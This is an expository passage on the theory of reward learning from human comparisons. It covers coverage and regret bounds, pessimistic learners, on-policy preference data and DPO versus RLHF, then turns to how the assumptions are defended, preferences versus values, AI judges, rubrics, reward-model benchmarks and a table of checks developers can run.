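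- $B$ is the largest permitted size of the weights.
- $\lambda$ is a small number that keeps the calculation well defined when some features never vary. It can be zero if the data cover every direction.
- $C$ is a numerical constant that does not depend on the problem.

As in the earlier four-option example, the left side gives little weight to errors on features that rarely vary in the data. With $\lambda = 0$, the square of the left side is the average of $\big((\hat\theta - \theta^*)^\top x_i\big)^2$ over the comparisons, so the left side is the typical error in the predicted reward difference for pairs like those in the data.

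Suppose a developer has 10,000 comparisons. The two responses differ by one unit in each, only in length in 9,900 of them and only in accuracy in the other 100. When choices are close to even, each comparison provides 0.25 units of statistical information about the weight of the feature that differs, so $m$ comparisons give a standard error of $2/\sqrt{m}$. That is about 0.02 for length and 0.2 for accuracy.

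The bound does not distinguish between these errors. The entry in $\Sigma$ is 0.99 for length and 0.01 for accuracy, so a typical error in either contributes about 0.0004 to the square of the left side. The difference between them matters once a policy produces responses unlike those in the data. The error in predicted reward is about 0.1 for a new response five units longer than a typical one, but about 1 for a response five units more accurate.

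Splitting the same 10,000 comparisons equally would give a standard error of 0.028 for both weights. Zhu and colleagues suggest choosing each new comparison to have a feature difference that the earlier data covered poorly.

If the two responses in every comparison are equally accurate, the data don't determine the weight on accuracy. An algorithm that prefers small weights will set it to zero, as if evaluators didn't care whether answers were true. The weight can also be undetermined when accuracy varies in every comparison. If the longer response is always more accurate, and the differences in length and accuracy are the same number of units, the data determine the sum of the two weights to within about 0.02 but not how to divide it between them. The learned reward may then favour long answers that are wrong.

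Adding features makes realizability more plausible, because the true reward is more likely to be in the class, but it also makes coverage harder to achieve, since every added feature is another direction that the comparisons have to cover.

### Why a cautious policy can succeed where a greedy one fails

A *greedy* policy picks whatever has the highest estimated reward, so it tends to pick options that the learner has overestimated. Suppose 100 styles of response rarely appear in the data. All have a true reward of 0, and their estimates are independent, each with a standard error of 0.2. The highest of the 100 estimates will be about 0.5. A common style has a true reward of 0.3, estimated with a standard error of 0.02. The greedy policy picks one of the rare styles and loses 0.3.

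A learner that subtracts three standard errors from each estimate scores the best-looking rare style at about −0.1 and the common style at 0.24, so it picks the common one.

Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic learner works on this principle. It considers every set of weights that the error bound allows and judges each policy by the worst of them. With $z_\pi$ for the average features of the policy's responses, measured from some reference response, and $f$ for the right side of the bound, its score for a policy is

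$$\hat J(\pi) = \hat\theta^\top z_\pi - f\,\big\|(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1/2} z_\pi\big\|.$$

The second term is large for policies whose responses have features that the comparisons rarely varied. In the earlier example with four options, only one of $n$ comparisons gives information about the bad ingredient. As $n$ grows, $f$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, but the factor multiplying $f$ grows as $\sqrt{n}$ for any option with that ingredient. The penalty on those options therefore never disappears, while the penalty on the best option does.

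The pessimistic policy's loss is at most a constant times $f$ times the same factor, calculated for the best policy. The data therefore need to cover only what the best policy does, whereas a greedy learner can err on any option it overestimates. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no learner can improve on this rate in the worst case by more than a constant factor.

A cautious learner will pass over a rare style even when it is the best. The exact method is also impractical for neural networks. Zhu and colleagues see their analysis as a reason to use the usual substitute, a penalty that keeps the trained policy close to a reference model.

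### From low error to low regret

A reward model's average error is measured on the responses in the data, but training changes which responses the policy produces. In the earlier example, the reward model ranked the worst of 1,000 responses first, so a policy that always picks the highest-scoring response would pick the worst one. If training penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model, the damage depends on how weak the penalty is.

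Suppose that one response in a thousand contains a serious flaw that makes it worth −5, and that the reward model gives it +5. All other responses are worth 0, and the model scores them correctly. Its average error on responses from the reference model is only 0.01. The optimal policy with a penalty weight of $\eta$ multiplies the reference model's odds of producing the flaw by $\exp(5/\eta)$:

| Penalty weight | Flawed responses | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
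|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 0.005 | −0.005 |
| 5 | 0.3% | 0.014 | −0.014 |
| 1 | 12.9% | 0.65 | −0.65 |
| 0.5 | 95.7% | 4.8 | −4.8 |

The reward model is the same in every row. A developer who watched only the learned reward would see steady improvement. Zhu and colleagues relate the failure of greedy policies to a 2022 finding by Gao and colleagues that the true reward rose during training and then fell.

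Low error does ensure low regret if the policy cannot move too far from the reference model. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average absolute error on the reference model's responses, and suppose that the trained policy and the best policy both meet Cho and Sun's coverage condition, which caps the ratio of their probabilities to the reference model's at $K$. The average error under either policy is then at most $K\varepsilon$. If the trained policy maximizes the learned reward among the policies that meet this condition, its regret is at most $2K\varepsilon$, because the learned reward can overrate it by at most $K\varepsilon$ and underrate the best policy by at most $K\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this bound is 0.1 for $K = 5$. For $K = 1{,}000$ it is 20, which is too large to guarantee anything in this example.

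Coverage in this sense is a matter of degree. Latham and Moharrami assume that the reference model gives every response a nonzero probability, but they point out that this alone does not ensure good coverage. A response with a probability of one in a billion could appear in the data but almost certainly won't.

### New prompts

The policy will also receive prompts that were not in its training set. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) studies this source of error separately. It assumes that the true reward is linear in known features and that the learner can look up the reward for any response, so the learner doesn't have to infer it from comparisons.

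If the training prompts covered every direction of the feature space, the learner would, with high probability, recover the true weights exactly given enough prompts. Li and colleagues consider this unrealistic for high-dimensional models, so they assume only that the part of any response's features outside the directions covered so far shrinks as prompts accumulate. Under this condition, the shortfall in reward for the best policy on the training prompts decreases in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $n$ is now the number of prompts.

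Real training stops after some number of steps $T$, which adds a term to the error bound of order $T^{-1/4}$ for gradient ascent and $T^{-1/8}$ for the stochastic version. Halving this term takes 16 times as many steps in the first case and 256 times as many in the second.

This helps explain why a policy that scores well on its training prompts also scores well on new ones. But if the reward model is wrong, the policy may earn high scores from it just as reliably, so the bound must also include the error from reward learning.

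### Comparing the current policy's own responses

Developers can reduce the mismatch between data and policy by collecting new comparisons during training. Suppose evaluators like responses that cite a source, but only 1% of the reference model's responses do. Exactly one response cites a source in about 2% of random pairs, so only about 200 of 10,000 comparisons help estimate how much evaluators value citations, and the estimate has a standard error of 0.14. Another 10,000 comparisons from the same model would reduce it to 0.10. If the first batch instead leads to a policy that cites sources 30% of the time, 42% of pairs from that policy will be informative, and 10,000 comparisons from it will give a standard error of 0.03.

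*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version for direct preference optimization. It measures how well the reference model covers the target policy with a coefficient that is larger when coverage is worse. A learner that uses only responses from the reference model needs, in the worst case, a number of comparisons proportional to this coefficient divided by the square of the permitted error. A learner that keeps sampling from its current policy needs, by the paper's account, a number proportional to the coefficient times the logarithm of one over the permitted error. With a coefficient of 1,000 and a permitted error of 0.1, ignoring constants, the first learner needs 100,000 comparisons and the second needs about 2,300.

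The logarithmic figure cannot hold for arbitrarily small errors, because labels are noisy however well the developer chooses the pairs. If the options in each pair differ by one unit, estimating a single weight with a standard error of 0.01 takes about 40,000 labels. Sampling from the current policy removes much of the need for extra labels caused by poor coverage, but the developer still needs enough labels to average out the noise.

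Each batch also has to exceed a minimum size. If citations are worth 0.2 and the first estimate has a standard error of 0.14, there is an 8% chance that the estimate will be negative. If it is, the policy will cite sources even less often, and the next batch will contain less evidence that could correct the error.

The proof assumes Bradley–Terry preferences and a realizable target. Kim and colleagues say that their results still hold, with an added error term, when the target is not realizable. They also assume that fresh labels follow the true preferences exactly. In practice, developers often get these labels from another AI model, because human labels are slow and expensive. The policy then converges to that model's preferences.

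### When direct preference optimization gives the same policy

Direct preference optimization skips the reward model, so its guarantees depend on which policies it can represent. With a penalty weight of $\beta$, the policy $\pi^*$ that RLHF aims for satisfies

$$r(A) - r(B) = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\right],$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model. Direct preference optimization substitutes the right side for the reward difference in the Bradley–Terry formula and fits the policy to the comparisons. It therefore reaches the same policy as RLHF if preferences follow Bradley–Terry, the network can represent $\pi^*$, the data are unlimited and connect all the responses that matter, and training finds the best fit.

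Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, claim that a further condition is necessary. They say the two methods have equivalent objectives if and only if $\pi^*$ gives each preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. This condition can fail when the reference model strongly favours the rejected response.

Their own equations do not support the "only if". Suppose the reference model produces B 100 times as often as A, evaluators' reward for A is 1 higher than for B, and $\beta = 1$. RLHF multiplies the odds of A by $e$, or about 2.7, so its optimal policy still produces B 37 times as often. To match the 73% of evaluators who choose A, direct preference optimization must also multiply the odds by $e$. The condition fails here, but both methods have the same optimal policy. The condition instead determines whether that policy produces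 the preferred response more often.

The two methods can differ when the other conditions fail. Yang and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Fisch and colleagues that the rewards implicit in direct preference optimization tend to grow without limit, which can leave even preferred responses with almost no probability. They also cite a 2024 finding by Lin and colleagues that these implicit rewards generalize worse to new kinds of data than an explicit reward model does. Coverage also matters because the loss in direct preference optimization depends only on responses in the dataset, so a response that appears in no comparison can become more likely during training without changing the loss. RLHF samples responses from the policy during training, so its penalty can also apply to responses outside the dataset.

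### What a developer can compute

If a reward model's features are fixed, a developer can calculate the comparison covariance before anyone labels the pairs, because it depends only on the responses. Even without this calculation, it is clear that 10,000 comparisons for a model with 12,288 features leave at least 2,288 directions in which the data contain no information.

After labelling, the developer can estimate a standard error for the score of any new response. Latham and Moharrami similarly derive a limit on the error in a trained policy's average reward. Unlike a standard error, their limit holds with a stated probability for a finite sample, but calculating it requires the value of $B$, the bound on the true weights, and nobody knows that value.

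The bound can also be too loose to use. For 8,192 features, a million comparisons and $B = 5$, the basic form of the bound on the weights is about 2,000, even if the unspecified constant is only 1, while the same assumptions already limit the error in any reward to 10.

A developer can estimate the average shift from the reference model to the trained policy by sampling responses from the trained policy and comparing their probabilities under the two models. The developer can't compute $K$, the largest ratio over all possible responses, which appears in the regret bound, because there are far too many responses to check. The pessimistic learner's guarantee depends on how well the data cover the best policy. The developer can't measure that coverage either, because it requires knowing the best policy, and a developer who knew it would not need to learn the reward.

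A developer cannot establish realizability by calculation, because the true reward is unknown, but can sometimes refute it by training a more flexible model and testing both models on held-out comparisons. In the joke example, a model with separate weights for the two kinds of prompt would lower the average loss by 0.096, so the single weight is inadequate. But the test works only where there are data. If the dataset contained no requests for condolence letters, both models would fit equally well, and the weight for jokes in those letters would be undetermined in the flexible model and wrong in the simple one.

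## How the assumptions are defended and what real training can check

Researchers usually defend the assumptions of a recovery theorem by arguing that a proof needs simple ones, that the model of human behavior predicts well, or that the model is close enough to the truth. They seldom claim that people satisfy the assumptions. Some argue instead that good choices ought to satisfy them, or that a developer can collect data in a way that makes them true.

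### Simplifying to get a proof

The most common defence of these assumptions is that they make a proof possible. That is a reason to study a model, but it isn't evidence that the assumptions are true, because false assumptions can also make a proof possible.

Philosophers of science distinguish two uses of idealization. In Galilean idealization, a term from Ernan McMullin (1985), a scientist simplifies a problem to solve it and later puts the complications back. Michael Weisberg (2007) contrasts this with minimalist idealization, in which the scientist keeps only the main cause of an effect to show what that cause does, and does not plan to restore the rest.

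Several assumptions in reward learning are Galilean, meaning that they simplify the problem and can be relaxed later. Lang and colleagues dropped full observability by adding a table of the evaluator's beliefs, and Chidambaram and colleagues replaced the shared reward with a distribution of rewards. The assumption that the planner is known is harder to drop. A physicist who adds friction to a model can measure it, but a learner can't determine a person's planner from any behaviour, so the theorem no longer holds without this assumption.

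Lang and colleagues' evaluator is a minimalist idealization. She is rational and her only fault is that she lacks information, so missing information must be what causes the deception. Isolating one cause in this way works well for explaining a failure, because one cause can be enough to produce it. But it gives little support to a recovery theorem, which needs every cause of failure to be absent at once.

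Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, use an assumption made for tractability more carefully. Their method, EARS, learns a reward from comparisons of imagined outcomes. It models the reward as a weighted sum of features because its procedure for choosing the next question requires that form. Their tests allow the true reward to be nonlinear, so they can measure how much this simplification affects the results.

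### Judging a model by its predictions

In a 1953 essay on method in economics, Milton Friedman argued that economists should judge a theory by its predictions, not by the realism of its assumptions. His example was an expert billiard player who makes shots as if he knew the laws of mechanics and could calculate the angles. A model that assumes he can do this will predict his shots well, even if he knows no mechanics.

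Predictive accuracy is a good defence of the Bradley–Terry curve, linear features or a single reward for many people if the aim is to predict which response similar evaluators will choose. But recovery theorems are about what people want, and a model can predict choices well while being wrong about that. Similarly, a model that assumes an expert billiard player calculates the physics of each shot can predict the shots well, but it is wrong about what the player knows.

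Developers usually test a reward model on *held-out* labels, which are labels not used in training. Good results on this test do not show that the model has recovered anyone's values, because different explanations of the same choices predict the same labels. In Xing's example, 88% of evaluators choose response A. This could be due to a large difference in reward, a smaller difference with evaluators paying closer attention, or habit. All three explanations predict that 88% of held-out labels will favour A and have the same average loss of 0.365.

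More held-out labels would not distinguish two explanations that give every choice the same probability, because both also give any set of labels the same probability. Held-out labels are good for detecting *overfitting*, where a model has memorized chance patterns in its training data. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, one of the networks that best predicted behaviour had learned almost nothing about the reward.

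Predicting choices after a change in conditions is a harder test. Shortening answer A without changing its content should remove its advantage if evaluators choose it only for its length, but not if they value the content. But the test can't distinguish a habit of choosing long answers from a real liking for them, since the advantage would disappear in both cases.

### Nearly true assumptions

A defender may say that an assumption is false but nearly true. This defence works only if we know how large the error is and have a robustness theorem showing that an error of that size does little harm.

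Such theorems cover a wrong but constant $\beta$, small errors about an evaluator's beliefs when no ambiguity remains, and some kinds of misfit in the reward model. Skalse and Abate show that any error in the discount factor or the dynamics, however small, can make the inferred reward badly wrong unless the reward is restricted further. Even where a theorem exists, the size of the error is often unknown, because measuring it requires tasks with known rewards.

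### Axioms for good choices

Economists often derive their models from axioms. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if someone's preferences over gambles satisfy a few axioms, she chooses as if she were maximizing the expected value of a utility function. A defender of such models can argue that anyone who violates the axioms is making a mistake, so a learner should disregard the violation.

At best, this defends an assumption about what a person would choose if she made no mistakes. But the learner's data are her actual choices, and an axiom about ideal choices doesn't describe how her actual choices differ from them. Luce's axiom concerns actual choice frequencies, but it isn't a plausible standard of good choice, since the commuter who treats red and blue buses alike violates it for a sensible reason.

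Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention another argument for Boltzmann rationality, that it describes how someone behaves when finding out which option is best takes energy. On this view, $\beta$ reflects how much effort finding out takes. A single $\beta$ then makes sense only if that effort is the same for every choice, and it isn't for the woman who understands coffee better than savings accounts.

They also question the axiom of *completeness*, which requires that, of any two options, a person prefers one or values both equally. Their example is someone choosing between a democracy where she risks severe poverty and a country with material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither. If she valued them equally, an extra \$100 in one country would make her prefer it, but it probably wouldn't.

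*Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) cites a 2019 study by Cettolin and Riedl in which about half the participants made choices inconsistent with standard models of rational preference. In comparison data, incomplete preferences could look like an even split between A and B that stays even when a slightly better version replaces A, although everyone prefers that version to A. Near-duplicate responses can produce the same pattern, so the triple test would reject Bradley–Terry without showing why it failed.

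Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose narrowing the range of possible planners by assuming *resource rationality*, which means that people make reasonable use of limited time, memory and attention. Habits, for example, save people the effort of planning. A learner built on this assumption would give more weight to choices people made after long thought, and would rule out the possibility that a person perfectly pursues the opposite of what she wants. They suggest that this may avoid the problem that made the preference for simplicity fail.

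The proposal is promising, but it depends on independent evidence about how much effort thinking takes. If a theorist may assume any amount, almost any behaviour can be resource-rational. A person might keep smoking because she likes it, or because she wants to quit but planning how would take too much effort.

### Collecting data that fit the assumption

Design is the only one of these defences that can make an assumption true. Bradley–Terry holds exactly, for instance, in the earlier dataset with independent good and bad sources. Pukdee and colleagues also show how to choose the two sources so that the data teach any chosen reward $r^*$. The sources must satisfy

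$$p_+(y \mid x) = \exp(r^*(x,y))\, p_-(y \mid x),$$

where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the probabilities that the good and bad sources produce response $y$ to prompt $x$.

For example, suppose the developer wants A to beat B in 90% of evaluations, which corresponds to a reward difference of log 9. If the bad source writes A 25% of the time and B 75%, the good source must write A 75% of the time and B 25%. A then wins with probability 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 and loses with probability 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, so it wins 90% of the comparisons between A and B. The theorem applies exactly, but the developer had to know the target reward to build the data.

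Design is more useful for assumptions about sampling. A developer can randomize the order of responses, choose pairs that vary in every feature, and record which evaluator gave each label. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues only compare imagined outcomes that differ in at most two features, because they expect this to make the comparisons easier to think about. Good design can make mistakes rarer and easier to measure, but it cannot identify which choices are mistakes when nobody knows the right answer.

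### What simulated evaluators can test

Many papers test their methods on simulated evaluators because the true reward is then known and can be compared with the learned one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on pandemic lockdown rules, insulin treatment for diabetes and highway driving. In one version, they used a Bradley–Terry model to generate labels from a known reward function, and the learner fitted the same kind of model to those labels. They then compared how the learned and true rewards ranked 500 runs of each task.

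EARS came closer to the true reward than a language model that wrote a reward function directly. The experiment is a fair test of whether EARS chooses useful features and questions, but it does not test Bradley–Terry, because the simulated labels follow the formula whether or not human choices do. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge that the Bradley–Terry assumption can be limiting. They also tried a simulated evaluator who never makes mistakes, again with a learner that assumes the evaluator makes none.

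In another version, a language model labelled the comparisons after reading a description of the goals. These labels need not follow either formula, so they test the learner better. They still don't show whether a person could sensibly compare a long, strict lockdown that leaves few patients in critical condition with milder rules that leave more.

Simulations are more informative about an assumption when the simulated evaluators violate it, as in Shah and colleagues' experiments with biased agents. Such simulations can measure how much harm a particular bias does, but only data from people can show whether people have that bias.

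### From preferences to values

Even a perfect account of someone's preferences would not settle whether satisfying them serves that person's values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most did not define values and relied heavily on preferences as a stand-in. It also found that AI researchers have largely assumed that behaviour reveals values without considering alternatives.

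Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences don't adequately represent values. A preference ranks two options but leaves out the reason. Suppose two people prefer the same short answer to a medical question, one because it admits uncertainty and the other because she is in a hurry. They will disagree about a longer answer that is more honest about what doctors don't know. A learner needs their reasons to predict which new answers each would endorse.

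*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) makes the same objection and adds that methods based on preferences can mistake addiction for what someone authentically wants. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) objects that training treats feedback the same way whether it comes from a deep moral commitment or a superficial taste. For example, if 88% of evaluators prefer bullet points and 88% prefer an answer that refuses to help a stalker, a Bradley–Terry model assigns a reward difference of about 2 in both cases. An answer that helps the stalker could then score as well as a refusal if only the harmful answer used bullet points.

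Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object to the form of a reward function, which adds up the value of separate moments. This makes it hard to represent the value of keeping a promise unless the description of each moment records the promise. A reward function also puts every value on one scale, although some values may have no common measure.

*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) illustrates this last problem with someone who chooses Lisbon over Barcelona. She may prefer Lisbon, be indifferent, or have had to choose without being able to say that either was better. The paper argues that a learner can't tell from her behaviour which of these explanations is right. That is clearly true of a single choice. If she still chose Lisbon when Barcelona came with a free dinner, that would be evidence against indifference, though she might not care about the dinner.

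One reply is that people often trade off their values easily. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this for buying groceries, planning travel and solving maths homework, and they think reward learning can be appropriate for such limited tasks.

Another reply is that a reward function can include values such as honesty and health as features. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see much in favour of this, but warn that evaluative concepts are more complicated than the word "feature" suggests. For instance, whether a research paper is novel depends on everything published before it. A large network might still learn to judge novelty. They partly concede this, noting that language models seem to approximate many such concepts. The objection that some values have no common measure is harder to answer, because adding features doesn't determine how to weigh one value against another.

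Another approach treats preferences as evidence about a standard instead of as the target. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say RLHF already works this way in practice, because evaluators usually judge how well a response follows instructions or avoids harm, not what they want for themselves. A recovery theorem could then be about inferring how well responses meet the standard from evaluators' noisy judgments. It would still assume that evaluators interpret the standard the same way, and it would not show that the standard is good.

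Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that people agree on standards for each role that an AI system fills. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* replies that these standards can also conflict, with no common measure for weighing them against each other. For example, a good assistant should be both honest and kind, but sometimes has to choose between the two. This is a fair objection to role-based standards as a solution to hard choices, but it doesn't show that preferences are a better target.

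Choice data cannot settle this dispute. Suppose one person thinks that a woman's choices express her values, and another thinks they express pressures she would reject on reflection. Both can accept the same fitted reward and predict the same choices while disagreeing about whether satisfying that reward is good for her. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) likewise argues that we can't tell from satisfied preferences whether a system respects people's agency or has shaped what they want.

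Interviews and later regrets provide other evidence of people's values. But as Li notes, what people say they want often differs from what they do, and their circumstances may prevent them from acting on their values. Someone still has to decide which evidence to trust.

### How developers train models now

The theorems fit the early RLHF recipe fairly well. According to Lambert, OpenAI first trained its 2022 model InstructGPT on about 10,000 examples of good answers. OpenAI then trained a reward model on comparisons for 33,000 prompts and used that reward model to train the language model on 31,000 prompts.

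Later recipes have more stages and more sources of feedback. Tülu 3, an openly documented model from 2024, was trained on about a million examples and a million comparisons, with a final stage on about 10,000 prompts whose answers were checked automatically. For DeepSeek R1, released in 2025, reinforcement learning on automatically checked reasoning problems was a main stage, and learned preference rewards were added near the end. Developers of the most complex models, including ChatGPT and Claude, have not published full recipes.

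By 2026, several developers were training separate specialist models and then combining their skills in one student model. The student writes a response, and the specialists' probabilities for each word or word fragment guide its training. Lambert reports nine specialists for Kimi K3 and more than ten each for DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra. A regret bound for a policy that maximizes a learned reward does not cover the student unless another result limits how far the student departs from such a policy.

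Much of the feedback now comes from AI models. Lambert says a human comparison costs \$1 to more than \$10, and an AI judgement less than a cent. As a rule of thumb, he describes human feedback as noisy but not very biased, and AI feedback as the reverse.

Suppose A's true reward exceeds B's by 1, and an AI judge has a bias of 0.3 toward A's style. For about \$10,000, a developer could buy a million AI labels and estimate the difference as 1.3, with a standard error of 0.002. The same money would buy 10,000 human labels at the lowest price. If the humans didn't share this bias, the estimate would be close to 1, with a standard error of 0.02.

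A fixed AI judge makes some assumptions easier to satisfy. Its preferences don't change over time, and a developer can cheaply ask it the same question many times. But if it picks one response over another 99.9% of the time because of a trivial difference, the Bradley–Terry model gives a large reward gap of 6.9. Lambert also notes that language models tend to rate their own responses more highly. Some developers therefore send difficult comparisons to people and the rest to AI models.

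In *Constitutional AI*, which Anthropic uses to train Claude, a model revises answers to fit a written list of principles. A model also uses these principles to compare pairs of answers, and the comparisons train a reward model. This replaces the assumption that evaluators share a reward with the assumption that the model comparing the answers interprets the principles correctly. If each comparison uses a randomly chosen principle that the reward model doesn't see, the principle is hidden context, and the reward model learns a kind of vote among the principles.

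OpenAI's Model Spec is a similar document, and Lambert reports that OpenAI has trained reasoning models to refer directly to its written policies. *Full-Stack Alignment* warns that vague principles fail in new situations and need constant fixes. Adding detail may help, but someone still has to interpret a written principle.

*Rubrics* are lists of criteria for judging the answer to one prompt. In Lambert's example, the prompt is a request for five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibition, and the criteria include that the answer lists exactly five and that each comes from a different culture. An AI judge can score the answer against the list. A rubric makes the features explicit, and someone chooses their weights instead of inferring them from comparisons.

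In one rubric format for science questions, an essential criterion can have a weight of 5 and an important one a weight of 3. If a trainer adds the weights, an answer that misses the essential point but meets two extra important criteria gains 6 points and loses 5. Under the rubric's instructions, missing an essential point invalidates an answer, but a weighted sum cannot guarantee that. Because the weights are visible, a developer can at least notice the problem.

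Training with automatic verifiers differs most from the setting of the theorems. A program runs tests on code or compares a mathematical answer with a known solution, and the result is the reward. This method doesn't need Bradley–Terry or a model of human error, because the learner doesn't infer anything from human choices. The developer instead assumes that an output that passes the check is what people want. Code can pass every test and still have a security flaw, so incomplete observation remains a problem.

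### What reward-model benchmarks measure

RewardBench, an early benchmark for reward models, measures how often a model scores the preferred response above the rejected one. For most of its tasks, RewardBench 2 (2025) instead tests whether the reward model scores the one good response above three rejected ones. This is harder, because a model that scores the good response above each rejected one 90% of the time, independently, ranks it first only 73% of the time.

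RM-Bench (2025) tests whether reward models can detect small errors and score responses correctly regardless of style. When style favoured the wrong response, leading models averaged 46.6% accuracy, worse than guessing. A benchmark like this can reveal a bias that held-out labels miss because they share it with the training data. But its answers come from the people or models that built it, so a high score still only shows agreement with their labels.

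Benchmarks also don't measure regret directly. Pukdee and colleagues note that a policy can earn high learned rewards without getting better at its task, and cite evidence that reward models with more varied scores train language models more effectively. Suppose two reward models have identical accuracy because they rank the same responses correctly, but one separates them by 0.01 and the other by 1. With a penalty weight of 1, the first raises the odds of the better response by 1% and the second multiplies them by 2.7.

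### Checks for an imagined dataset

Suppose a developer has 50,000 comparisons of chatbot responses, made by 300 people, with one label for each pair. The records contain the prompts, responses and choices, but not who made each choice or how long it took. The developer could use these records to look for poor coverage and to compare simple reward models with more flexible ones. Most of the other checks need new data.

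| Assumption | Observable sign of failure | Extra data needed | What stays unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data single out the reward | Rewards that fit equally well disagree about a new task | Choices by the same people in varied environments | Whether the reward carries over to settings nobody has tried |
| The learner knows the planner | People often choose the worse response when the answer is known | Tasks with agreed goals and known answers | Which choices are mistakes when the goal is in dispute |
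| Attention is equal and habits don't matter | Choices change with order, length or time pressure | Randomized order, matched lengths and response times | Whether a lasting liking for a format is a habit or a taste |
| Preferences follow Bradley–Terry | Preferences fail the triple test | Many labels for all three pairs in sets of three | Win rates for pairs that nobody compares |
| Evaluators share one preference | People disagree with others more than with themselves | Evaluator identities, repeat labels and an option to abstain | Whether one person's unit of reward equals another's |
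| Evaluators see and understand everything | Judgements change with fuller information | Informed re-judging and deliberately inserted flaws | Flaws that experts also miss |
| Preferences do not change | Agreement falls as the time between repeats grows | Repeats at several intervals and a group without the system | Which of a person's preferences should count |
| The learner can represent the reward | A more flexible model predicts held-out labels better | Comparisons on more varied prompts | Whether any model in use contains the true reward |
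| The data cover the policy | Scores for the policy's responses have large standard errors | Comparisons of the trained policy's own responses | How well the data cover the unknown best policy |
| Preferences represent values | People reject their own choices on reflection | Reasons, interviews and later reflections | Whether the choice or the reflection expresses their values |
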